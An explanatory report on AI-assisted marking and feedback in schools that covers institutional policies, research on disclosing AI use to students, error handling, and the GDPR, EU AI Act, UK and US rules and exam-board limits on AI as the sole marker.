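A policy is harder to check than a comment on an essay. Amina's teacher can compare the comment with her work, but a policy has to be checked against what the school is willing to do. An AI draft might include "a second teacher will verify all AI-assisted marks" because that sounds plausible in such a policy. If nobody deletes it, the school has promised parents a check that no one carries out. Policy templates carry the same risk, and both the National Governance Association and Third Space Learning offer help of this kind.

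The owner can find most of these rules by asking who will carry out each one and when. If nobody has agreed to carry out a rule, the owner should delete it or assign it to someone. The owner also needs to know what went into the prompt, because the department warns that a school may infringe copyright if it publishes an AI-written policy based on another school's policy without that school's permission.

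### How three sets of rules compare

Exeter and LSE have written detailed rules for their markers. The Department for Education's materials are broader because each school in England is supposed to add its own policy.

| | University of Exeter | Gordon and Walker (LSE) | Department for Education (schools in England) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Mainly improving feedback or notes that a person has written; approved pilots | Similar uses, including drafting feedback from a marker's own summary; no independent AI marking except for objective tests such as multiple choice | Drafting feedback; low-stakes marking; no summative judgements |
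| Who agrees to the use | Departmental director | Staff follow university and departmental rules | School leaders, through a policy and a list of approved tools |
| Who reads the work | A human subject expert, always | The marker, "except in specific circumstances" | Staff must check the output |
| Records | None required, apart from a suggested declaration | None specified | Evidence of ownership, approved systems and decisions where AI handles personal data |
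| Telling students | Required, with a suggested form of words | Required, including when and how staff use AI | Staff should be transparent and consider whether to acknowledge AI |
| Date and review | May 2026; no named author or review date | Approved November 2025; named authors; review after a pilot year | Revised May 2026 |

Markers at both universities mostly use AI after they have made a judgement. In one of LSE's examples, a lecturer with over 100 essays to mark in two weeks writes an anonymous summary for each student, noting which criteria the essay met and roughly how well. Microsoft's Copilot turns the summary into feedback, which the lecturer checks and adapts. The AI never receives the essay. Judging the essay first removes most of the risk of anchoring, but the lecturer still has to do all the reading. A school that uses a tool like Markly, which drafts comments directly from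 students' work, can't simply copy the universities' rules, because they assume the marker makes a judgement before the AI drafts anything.

A reader of either document would need to ask its owner to clarify some points. LSE doesn't explain which "specific circumstances" excuse a marker from reading the work first. Exeter's list of banned practices has two exceptions, for approved pilots and for students who have consented, and a marker can't easily tell whether consent alone is enough. LSE at least names the people to ask. Its pilot year, 2025/26, has ended, so anyone relying on its document also needs to find out the outcome of the review.

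Neither university requires markers to record that they read the work. NCFE recommends a statement of how the assessor verified the AI's output, which would fill that gap. A school could reasonably combine this statement with Exeter's rule that a subject expert reads every piece of work and with LSE's named authors and review date.

### Telling students that AI was used

Students tend to think less of feedback once they know AI wrote it. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes a study by Nazaretsky and colleagues (2026) in which students rated real human and AI feedback before and after learning which was which. Their ratings of the AI feedback fell, especially for how genuine it seemed. *MOSAIC-F* (2025) describes what appears to be the same research, with over 450 university students, and reports that ratings often fell even when the feedback was of comparable quality.

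*AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), a study of more than 220 trainee teachers, similarly found that those who received AI feedback rated it as fairer when they thought a person had written it. But their feelings after reading the feedback depended on its quality, with no clear link to who or what had written it.

The effect isn't universal. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* also cites work by Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus in which people trusted the feedback provider more, particularly its expertise, when the researchers attributed the feedback to AI. The findings may be compatible, because a student can trust an AI on grammar and still find its praise worthless.

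Students may ignore comments they think are insincere, but lower ratings don't prove that they learn less. The higher ratings before disclosure depended partly on a mistaken belief about who had written the feedback, so a school that stays quiet about using AI to protect those ratings is relying on its students not finding out.

Students may well find out that AI wrote their feedback. *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* asked students to tell AI feedback from human feedback. They were right every time in a writing course and about 70% of the time in an operating systems course. Teachers interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) disagreed about whether to tell students they had used AI. One would always tell them, because students already recognised AI text, while another expected students to dismiss the feedback as useless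 if they knew. The one student in the study accepted AI wording if it reflected the teacher's own reading of the work, but rejected feedback that a teacher had pasted in without reading. For that student, discovering undisclosed AI use would be a reason to go to someone else for help.

This is only one student's view, but it identifies a case that the label "AI feedback" leaves out, a draft that a teacher has read and corrected. The studies of disclosure mainly compare feedback from an AI with feedback from a person. The closest evidence on corrected drafts comes from the machine learning course that Mahinpei and colleagues studied, where teaching assistants judged each answer before seeing a draft. Students who rated their feedback didn't find the AI-assisted comments less useful. The students interviewed generally couldn't tell which comments had involved AI and didn't bring up any loss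 of trust, but all preferred to have a human involved.

So the case for disclosure is stronger than the fall in ratings suggests, if the school also tells students what the teacher did. Amina's teacher could write, "An AI tool drafted part of this comment. I read your essay, corrected the draft and decided the mark." If the teacher hasn't read the essay, this note is worse than saying nothing, because it is false.

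Exeter suggests that markers consider sharing its declaration well before marking starts, but the declaration states that a human has already reviewed and approved all the feedback, which markers can only promise at that point. A school could explain its general practice to families at the start of the year and add a short note to individual pieces of work once the teacher has reviewed them.

Schools should also reserve the note for uses of AI that students would care about. Exeter's declaration has a tick box for checking spelling and grammar, whereas LSE doesn't count ordinary proofreading tools as AI-assisted marking. LSE's approach suits schools better, because students will stop reading the notes if every spelling check produces one.

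With younger children, parents are the more important audience. One teacher in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* wanted to tell older students about AI use but not younger ones. The same teacher thought parents who found out that AI had written a message to them would decide the school didn't care about their child. If that is right, parents should hear about it from the school first. In 2025 BCS wanted the department to clarify how teachers should tell parents. The 2026 staff videos still leave teachers to consider whether a particular use needs acknowledging, so the school's guidance has to settle it.

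### Correcting an error after release

Suppose Amina's teacher had missed the mistake, and Amina had spent an evening adding a paragraph on tactics when her essay already had one. A teacher can correct a formative comment in a quick conversation in the next lesson. The teacher should say plainly that the comment was wrong, so that Amina doesn't conclude that her original paragraph was too weak to count.

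A wrong mark takes more work to correct because it may have been copied elsewhere. The school has to change it in the marks database and in any report, and revisit any decision that relied on it, such as a change of set. If a reference or report has gone to an outside body, the school should send a corrected version and explain what changed.

The teacher should then check the rest of the batch. If the tool missed a paragraph on the fake retreat in one essay, it may have missed similar passages in others, and students who believed its comments won't have complained.

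A short log makes these patterns visible. Each entry needs the date, the tool and its version, what the draft got wrong, whether the error reached a student, and what the school did about it. Errors that teachers catch before release belong in the log too. In the earlier example of 150 drafts, 12 contained serious errors and the teacher caught six. A log of complaints alone might contain one or two of the six that went out, which would make the tool look much safer than it is.

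Schools shouldn't use the log to rank teachers. The teacher with the most entries may be the one who reads most carefully, and the others would soon learn to report less.

The department already wants schools to have clear ways to report safeguarding and wellbeing concerns linked to AI. These would cover a draft that reveals another child's private information, but schools also need a simpler route for ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a history essay.

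### Hearing a complaint

If Amina's parents challenge her mark, a different teacher should read the essay and decide on a mark before looking at the AI draft or the original mark, for the same reason that the first reviewer should. The teacher should then compare the new mark with the school's records. Asking the same tool to mark the essay again isn't an independent check, because the tool may repeat any mistake it made.

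Someone may complain that a teacher judged the work badly, or that no teacher judged it at all. LSE won't accept challenges to academic judgement where staff have used AI appropriately, in line with standard university regulations. That rule covers a student who thinks a marker was too harsh. It shouldn't protect an AI-generated mark that nobody checked, because no academic judgement was made. To tell the two cases apart, the university needs evidence that someone read the work, but its AI guidance doesn't require markers to keep any. A school without such records would have the same difficulty, even if its teachers had been careful.

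The National Governance Association reports that schools are receiving more complaints written with AI, and that these can be longer and more complex. It advises schools to identify the main issues and respond constructively. The Department for Education wants a person, rather than AI, to write messages that involve concern or a sensitive context. An AI-written reply is also unlikely to reassure a family that suspects nobody read their child's essay.

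Correcting Amina's mark resolves her family's complaint, but if the complaint also reveals a fault in the tool, the head still has to report the fault to the supplier and find out which other students it affected.

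## What the law counts as human involvement

Under EU and UK data protection law, human involvement means that a person had real influence over the decision, so clicking "approve" on an AI mark may not count. This test matters only for decisions that seriously affect the student. The strictest rules in the EU's AI Act, by contrast, can cover a marking tool however carefully teachers check its output. US federal law has no general rule on the subject.

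### The EU rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR can apply to marking because exam answers and examiners' comments are personal data, as the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2017 in a case about a trainee accountant's exam script.

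An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A state school would struggle to rely on a contract, and a family can hardly consent freely when the school controls the mark. National law is therefore the most likely basis. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, adds that such decisions should not concern children. Courts use recitals to interpret the law, but recitals aren't binding.

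The GDPR doesn't define how much a person has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture isn't enough and that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The leading judgment on Article 22 is about credit scores. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a woman who had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

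The court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself the automated decision. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender generally couldn't explain the score. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains.

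A teacher who always accepts the AI's mark looks rather like those banks. By analogy, the AI's mark could count as the decision and the teacher's approval as a formality. This is an interpretation, because the ruling involved two separate companies, while a school usually controls both the tool and the final mark, so a student knows whom to ask for an explanation. Verfassungsblog (2023) also points out that the court relied heavily on the German court's description of what lenders did.

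A high acceptance rate for AI drafts wouldn't prove a lack of human involvement, because a teacher may have read the work and agreed with the draft. A court would need evidence of what the teacher did before approving the mark.

### What changed in the UK

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their performance.

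The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. A school in England can therefore let software make many significant decisions without a human, as long as the school has a lawful reason to use the data and provides the safeguards. These require the school to tell the student about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.

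The law is stricter when a decision uses sensitive data such as health information, as many decisions about special needs do. A fully automated decision then needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in contract or law.

Section 80 also contains a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. Giving someone an "accept" button would probably meet that test. Parliament chose different words for everyone else, which suggests that a school needs more human involvement than clicking a button.

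### What the UK regulator expects of a reviewer

The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what meaningful human involvement requires. The right-hand column below applies its criteria to marking, which the ICO doesn't do.

| What the ICO expects | What it would probably mean for an AI mark |
|---|---|
| The reviewer assesses the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome | The teacher checks the mark before the school releases or uses it |
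| The reviewer can influence the outcome | The software lets the teacher enter a different mark |
| The reviewer has the discretion and authority to change the decision | The teacher doesn't need special permission to overrule the AI |
| The reviewer has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | The teacher knows, for example, that the tool marks harshly or misses paraphrased answers |
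| The reviewer takes the relevant data and factors into account | The teacher reads the student's work as well as the AI's explanation |

The ICO expects the reviewer to apply these criteria to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. A school that reviews a tenth of its AI marks would have meaningful human involvement in only that tenth, even if the sample helps it find faults.

Designing the system and typing in the data don't count as human involvement. Reviewing a decision after the school has applied it doesn't count either, though the school may still have to offer such a review as a safeguard. The ICO also advises organisations to record how a person was involved.

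In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness. A manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which the ICO considers meaningful human involvement. The manager uses the system's record as evidence but makes the judgement personally. A teacher could use an AI's comments on an essay in the same way.

The Act's wording is settled law, but the list of criteria is the regulator's interpretation. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026). It will inform a statutory code that courts must take into account in relevant cases. The core idea is older than the Act. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* notes that the regulator's guidance already rejected a "rubber stamp" under the previous law.

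SCHUFA doesn't bind UK courts, because the CJEU decided it after the UK had left the EU's legal system, but they can still consider its reasoning.

### Which school tools the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act regulates a product according to what its supplier intends it to be used for. Annex III lists four high-risk uses in education:

- deciding admission or assigning people to schools and courses
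- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access
- monitoring students for cheating during tests

High-risk tools are legal, but they have to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a tool off this list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules by writing "the teacher makes the final decision" in its terms.

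The draft guidelines separate formative from summative assessment. The table lists some of the Commission's examples, which also appear on its page *Education and vocational training*.

| What the tool does | Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Gives students feedback on their pronunciation that doesn't affect grades | Not high-risk |
| Proposes grades for quizzes that count towards a final result | High-risk |
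| Writes end-of-unit reports with grades that the teacher later uses to decide final grades | High-risk |
| Recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | High-risk |
| Averages marks according to set weights | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Flags unusual patterns in marks that teachers have already given | Exempt as a check on past decisions |

The end-of-unit reports are the most awkward example for schools. The tool gives students useful feedback as they learn, but it is high-risk because the teacher also uses its output for grades.

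The exclusion of formative tools is less secure than it looks in the table. Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", and much formative feedback is used that way. The Commission reads the provision as covering only evaluations that contribute to a final decision affecting a student's path. This is sensible, since an error in a practice exercise does little harm, but a court could take the words more literally. Commission guidelines don't bind the courts even once they are final.

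Assessment companies have pushed for proportionate regulation. In *Not all AI in assessment is high risk*, the e-Assessment Association (eAA), a trade body, responded to the Commission's consultation by asking for rules informed by evidence from organisations that already run digital assessments.

### When a drafting tool might be exempt

A tool that only drafts formative comments doesn't need an exemption if the Commission's reading is right. For tools that do fall within Annex III, Article 6(3) exempts those that:

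- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- do preparatory work for an assessment

Meeting one of these conditions is enough, but the Commission wants suppliers to interpret them narrowly. The supplier makes the initial assessment itself.

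If a teacher marks coursework and writes notes, there is a good case for exempting an AI tool that turns the notes into clear sentences, because it improves finished work without changing the result. The London School of Economics allows its markers to use AI in much this way.

A tool that reads the coursework and suggests 14 out of 20 has a much weaker case for being treated as preparatory. The Commission doesn't regard a specific recommendation or evaluation as preparatory, because the recommendation or evaluation plays a decisive part in the decision. A supplier can't avoid the rules by splitting the job between several modules, since the Commission would assess the combined system.

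Showing the AI's mark only after the teacher has chosen one probably doesn't make the tool exempt either, because an AI that marks the work independently does more than improve the teacher's result or check it against past decisions. A school with an excellent review process could therefore still be using a high-risk tool.

None of the exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Commission notes that education tools in Annex III often do this by analysing or predicting a student's academic path. A tool that predicts grades from a year of marks clearly profiles students. Marking a single essay is a less certain case, because the definition of profiling requires the system to evaluate something about the person, and a supplier might argue that the tool evaluates only the essay.

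Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. A school that set up a general chatbot to mark coursework might be doing this. It is unclear whether one teacher pasting in one essay would have the same effect.

### Human oversight, and when the rules start

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also specifically mentions automation bias, so suppliers must help reviewers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system. One way to help would be to hide the AI's mark until the teacher has chosen one, but the article doesn't require this.

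Schools have duties of their own under Article 26 as "deployers", the Act's word for organisations that use a system. They must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article sets no minimum time for review, but a school that allows a teacher ten seconds per essay would find it hard to argue that it had provided the necessary support.

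Schools must also monitor the system, report serious problems, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must tell staff before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and tell students when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. State schools may also have to register their use of the system and assess its effect on people's rights.

No school has to meet these duties yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the changes. The start date for education and the other Annex III areas is now 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market may have a grace period, so a school will need to ask its supplier which date applies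 to its tool.

The delay doesn't affect the GDPR, which already applies. The AI Act's ban on using AI to infer students' emotions in schools is also in force, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A tool that gave lower marks to students who looked bored on camera would be illegal even if a person reviewed every mark.

The EU AI Act doesn't generally apply to schools in England that use a tool only within the UK, but their suppliers may build its requirements into products they also sell in the EU.

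### What US law requires

No federal privacy law requires a teacher to review a mark given by AI. The main law on student records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), covers schools that receive federal education funding. Under the Act, parents can inspect their child's records and ask the school to correct anything inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses, they can have a hearing.

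FERPA lets parents ask a school to correct a wrongly recorded mark, such as an 11 entered for a child who earned 14, but it generally doesn't let them dispute whether the essay deserved the mark it was given. A stored AI draft may itself be an education record that parents can ask to see, though this depends on how the school keeps it. FERPA also limits what a school can share with an AI supplier without parental consent. Usually, the supplier must be doing work that staff would otherwise do, and the school must control how it uses the records.

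Disability law comes closer to requiring human decisions, although it doesn't mention AI. Under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), qualified professionals and the child's parent decide together whether the child is eligible for special education. A school can't base that decision, or its choice of a suitable programme, on a single measure alone. The regulations under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act also require a group that includes people who know the child to make placement decisions. An AI score could be part of the evidence, but it couldn't replace the group.

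Among state laws, Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 has come closest to a general right of human review. The version passed in 2024 covers AI decisions that significantly affect access to education. Someone who receives an adverse decision can appeal, with human review where technically feasible, so the human check comes after the decision. The law is aimed at those "doing business" in Colorado, so its effect on public schools is doubtful. Legislators later postponed the start to June 2026 and came under pressure to rewrite the law, so a school there would need to check the current version.

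California's privacy regulations on automated decisions have a test much like the ICO's. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply from January 2027, and the decisions covered include admissions, diplomas, suspensions and expulsions. The rules apply only to larger for-profit businesses, so they could cover a company that runs a private college but not a public school.

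Neither state's law requires a public school teacher to read an essay before approving the AI's mark. Any such requirement is more likely to come from the district.

### A homework comment

If a 12-year-old receives AI-written advice to add evidence to the second paragraph of a practice essay, and nobody checks it first, there is no human involvement. Article 22 and its UK replacement probably still don't apply, because one piece of advice on homework rarely has a significant effect.

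That is an interpretation, and a school shouldn't rely on it too heavily. The ICO lists "personalised learning" among the areas where decisions may be significant, and warns that something minor for most people can matter more to a child. A year of automated comments that steered a student towards easier work would be harder to dismiss as insignificant than a single comment. Data protection law also requires personal data to be accurate and used fairly, whether or not a decision is significant.

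Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a tool that drafts homework comments isn't high-risk if its output isn't used in grading. In the US, no federal law requires anyone to review the comments. So a teacher's strongest reasons to check an ordinary homework comment are usually official guidance or school policy, and the benefit to the student.

### A coursework mark approved in seconds

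An AI tool suggests 31 out of 50 for coursework that counts towards a qualification. The log shows that the teacher opened the suggestion and approved it four seconds later.

The decision is probably significant, since the ICO gives awarding grades as an example of a decision that may be. The teacher also had the authority to change the mark. But nobody can read coursework in four seconds, so unless the teacher had read it earlier, they did not consider the most relevant evidence. Under the ICO's criteria, the decision would therefore count as solely automated, despite the teacher's nominal involvement.

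The log alone can't prove whether the teacher was really involved. A teacher who read the coursework on paper the night before and wrote down a mark of 31 could reasonably approve the AI's matching mark in four seconds. The teacher's note of that mark would show that the involvement was real.

If there was no earlier reading, letting the AI decide doesn't automatically put a UK school in breach of data protection law, but the school has probably broken the law by failing to provide the safeguards. A school that believes its teachers are reviewing the marks won't have told students that a machine decided them. In the EU, the school would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, and SCHUFA would make it harder to argue that the quick approval made the mark a human decision.

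Under the AI Act, a tool that suggests marks for a qualification is high-risk no matter how long the teacher spends on each script. Qualification rules may forbid using such a tool even where data protection law allows it.

### A set placement based on an AI score

A school gives its new 11-year-olds an adaptive maths test. An AI scores each child out of 100, and the school puts everyone below 60 in the lower set. In England, a lower set can eventually lead to the foundation tier of the maths GCSE, where the highest grade is 5 out of 9. A parent would have a good argument that the placement is significant, but no rule settles this for every set in every school.

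A person at the school chose 60 as the cut-off, but choosing a number in advance doesn't count as considering any child's case. The ICO accepts that software applying a simple human rule may not be making a decision of its own, as when a shop decides in advance which payment cards it takes. The school's system is different because the AI first evaluates the child, and the cut-off only acts on that evaluation.

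This example is also closer to SCHUFA than the coursework mark is, especially if an outside company calculates the score and can't or won't explain it. If the school follows the score almost every time, an EU court could treat the scoring itself as the decision.

For the involvement to be meaningful, the head of maths could look at every proposed placement before the lists go out, compare the score with classwork and the primary school's information, and move children when the evidence supports a different placement. Checking only the closest calls, the children who scored between 55 and 65, would leave all the other placements automated, including the placement of a child who is strong at maths but was ill on the day and scored 30.

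Under the AI Act, the tool would very probably be high-risk, because the Commission's examples include tools that recommend a class level to teachers. This would be the case even if the head of maths overruled every score.

In the US, the protections in IDEA and Section 504 apply to special education placement, which doesn't normally include placement in an ordinary maths set. If a school wants to move a child with a disability into a separate special education class, those laws require a group to make the decision. For most other children, no federal law gives parents the right to have a person reconsider the AI's score, though a parent in the UK could demand this if the placement decision was automated and significant.

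## Grades, placement and discipline: limits on automation and the dispute over them

Exam regulators and some school systems reserve certain judgements about students for people, even where data protection law would let software make them. In England, AI can't be the only marker of work for a regulated qualification. New York City bars school staff from using AI at all to grade students or to decide their placement or promotion. Supporters of AI marking answer that human markers make many mistakes too, and that nobody asks examiners to explain their thinking.

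### The exam boards' rule on marking

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ) represents the UK's main exam boards and writes common rules for the centres that run their qualifications. Most of JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) is about students who cheat with AI, but a short passage covers teachers who mark with it. It matters most for coursework and other non-exam assessment, which teachers often mark themselves. The rule has four parts:

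- A centre may let its assessors use AI to help them mark, after careful thought about data privacy.
- AI can help with the marking but can't do it alone.
- A human assessor must read every piece of work in full and decide its mark "regardless of the outcomes of an AI tool".
- Whoever assesses the work answers for the result, even if AI suggested it.

A teacher with 25 pieces of history coursework might read five in full, agree with the AI's mark on all five and accept the other 20 unread. That teacher has broken the rule 20 times, even if every mark is right. Reading only the paragraphs the AI has highlighted also breaks the rule. Reading every piece in full takes most of the time the AI could have saved.

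JCQ, like NCFE, doesn't tell assessors to read the work before looking at the AI's mark. But a mark decided "regardless" of the tool ought to be the one the assessor would have given without it, and the surest way to get that is for assessors to record their own mark before they see the AI's.

The rules on students' use of AI create a further problem for AI marking. Students may use a chatbot as a source in some coursework if they acknowledge it, but they can't earn credit for anything they haven't shown independently. They have to hand in a copy of the chatbot's output with a short explanation of how they used it, and the assessor takes this into account when marking. An AI marker that receives only the essay could give full credit for a paragraph that the student acknowledged taking from ChatGPT.

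### What the head of centre has to do

The head of centre, usually the headteacher, answers to the exam boards for how a school runs its assessments. Under JCQ's general regulations, the head of centre must have arrangements to ensure that students produce their coursework, and teachers authenticate and mark it, as the boards instruct. Authenticating work means confirming that it is the student's own.

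So the assessor answers for the mark and the head answers for the system that produced it. If a teacher lets an AI tool mark alone because nobody mentioned the rule, the centre is at fault as well, since JCQ requires centres to make sure that teachers know it. Centres must also:

- keep a malpractice policy that covers AI and is available for inspection
- make sure teachers and assessors are familiar with AI tools, their risks and the tools for detecting AI text
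- make sure teachers and heads of department submit only work they are confident is the student's own
- have a process for dealing with suspected AI misuse that comes to light before the student signs the declaration of authorship

None of this tells a head how to check whether an assessor has read the coursework. JCQ asks for clear records when a student's use of AI has affected a mark, in case of an appeal or a check by the exam board, but its passage on AI marking has no similar requirement. A head who wants evidence could ask assessors to keep their provisional marks.

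### Ofqual's position

Ofqual has applied the same limit to all organisations that award regulated qualifications in England. In a September 2023 letter, it told them that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules, which require human judgement in marking decisions (Ofqual, 2024). Ofqual was also worried that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency would make results unfair. It described its approach as precautionary and left room to revise it if better evidence emerged.

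*AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, bases the ban on Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", which excludes software. Gateway applies the ban both to work that centres mark and to work it marks itself.

The ban doesn't cover all marking by computer. Under the 2024 policy, a program doesn't count as AI if it applies answers fixed by human experts and can't adapt beyond them, so an exam board can still have a machine score multiple-choice papers.

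It is less clear how much of the marking an AI could do with a person involved. In its January 2026 working paper, Ofqual usually describes the ban as applying to AI as the sole means of deciding a mark, but once uses the phrase "sole or primary marker". If an AI marked every script and examiners re-marked a tenth of them, either wording would rule this out, because the AI alone would have decided the marks for the other nine-tenths. If examiners re-marked every script, only the word "primary" would seem to rule it out. Ofqual leaves open how much human involvement accountability requires.

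The regulator is much more enthusiastic about using AI to check human marking. When an examiner gives an essay 9 out of 20 and an AI gives it 16, a senior examiner can reread the essay, and the AI has been useful even if its 16 was wrong. AI can also pick out unusual answers that need a closer look.

On 16 July 2026, Ofqual replaced the 2024 policy with an updated version, which adds efficiency, productivity and growth to the earlier stated aims of fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation. The limit on marking hasn't changed, and Ofqual said in its notice of the update that "our regulatory approach remains the same". BATOD reproduced the notice for teachers of deaf children in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

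Sir Ian Bauckham, the chief regulator, has defended the limit on two grounds. In January 2026 he told MPs that AI was not yet ready to mark GCSE and A-level papers, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). That claim is getting harder to defend on accuracy alone, because in the GCSE study by Fox and colleagues the best models agreed with examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. His second ground is trust, and a more accurate model wouldn't answer that argument by itself. Writing in the education magazine Tes, Bauckham argues that students legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their exams, and that the system works because people trust it.

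### New York City's ban

On 24 March 2026, New York City Public Schools, the largest school system in the United States, announced guidance that sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green categories. The announcement listed grading and behaviour monitoring among the prohibited uses (New York City Public Schools, 2026).

The guidance was less strict than the announcement. BK Reader's *NYC Sets Limits on AI Use For Teachers* reproduces the red list, whose entry on grading leaves the teacher to determine what a student knows and adds that "AI-generated data is advisory only". Under that wording, a teacher could reasonably have used AI in grading by asking a chatbot for a suggested mark, reading the essay and making the final decision.

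The entry on other decisions similarly required "qualified human decision-making" for placement, discipline and promotion, which left room for an AI to make a recommendation. Another entry allowed educators, leaders or students to override any "algorithmic pathway" through a child's courses, so the district evidently expected schools might use one.

Families and staff could comment until 8 May. New York City Public Schools then adopted a policy for the 2026–27 school year that covers the matter in one sentence and drops the advisory wording.

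| Use | March 2026 guidance | 2026–27 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | Teacher decides; AI data "advisory only" | Staff may not use AI |
| Placement, promotion, graduation | Qualified person decides | Staff may not use AI |
| Discipline | Qualified person decides | Not named, but "other decisions about students" would cover it |
| Behaviour monitoring | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Read literally, the new policy stops a teacher from asking an AI for a second opinion on a grade, which is close to the use Ofqual most wants to encourage. The policy also describes AI broadly, as systems that find patterns, make predictions or create content. The ban would therefore cover a program that predicts which students will fail ninth grade, if a school used it to decide who moves up.

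The policy doesn't define grading, so it is unclear whether a teacher may have AI draft a comment that carries no mark. The district has approved five AI pilots for high schools, and describes the tools as a way to give students practice with feedback while the teacher works with another group. A student in a pilot might get comments on a paragraph directly from an AI, but the teacher can't use AI to suggest a score for it. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to keep AI out of decisions with consequences, but comments can reveal a grade, and teachers can use practice work to decide one.

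District approval of a tool also gives teachers little evidence that its judgements are sound, because approval is currently based on a review of data privacy and security. The district plans to extend the review to bias and teaching effectiveness, and an advisory coalition is due to recommend further changes in April 2027.

### Agreement with examiners can mislead

The usual evidence for AI marking is that its marks match those of human examiners. Ofqual considers this insufficient because a high-stakes mark must also be valid, meaning there must be good evidence that it reflects the knowledge and skills the exam is meant to test.

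A model can easily match examiners' marks without rewarding the same qualities. History examiners reward a well-supported argument, and students who argue well also tend to write more, so a model that marked mainly on length could match the examiners on most past scripts. It would then undermark a student who made an excellent case in a page and a half, and overmark one who padded a weak case to four pages. Once teachers worked out that longer answers got higher marks, they would coach students to pad, and the model's marks would stop matching the examiners' at all. The original comparison with past scripts would not have revealed this risk.

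Designers of older scoring programs chose which features of an essay counted, so they could at least rule out irrelevant ones. Nobody chooses the features a language model responds to, so researchers have to investigate them afterward. Asking the model to explain a score isn't enough, because its explanation can differ from what produced the score.

The working paper cites an experiment by Vafa and colleagues (2024) in which an AI model gave good directions through New York. When the researchers introduced detours, its performance dropped sharply, and it turned out not to have a valid map of the city. Exam scripts contain many unexpected answers. A student may reach the right answer by a method that isn't in the mark scheme, or make a good point in the wrong part of the answer. Human markers can also handle these cases poorly, but Ofqual argues that even a weak marker can fall back on understanding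 the sentences. Researchers dispute whether language models understand anything in that sense. Either way, an exam board should test a model on unusual answers as well as typical ones.

### Evidence for each exam and each group

Exam boards in England write new GCSE and A-level papers for every session and almost never try the questions out on students first. A model that marked last summer's questions well will therefore have to mark different ones this summer. Fox and colleagues' English result came from eight questions, so it can't show how well the same models would mark a new question on an unfamiliar poem.

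A board could have examiners mark the first few thousand scripts, test the AI against them, and use it on the rest only if it did well. That would take time and money for every paper in the few weeks before results. Ofqual concludes that there is no general case for the validity of AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, but that it may be more workable where similar tasks and candidates recur, because the investment in testing then benefits many sessions.

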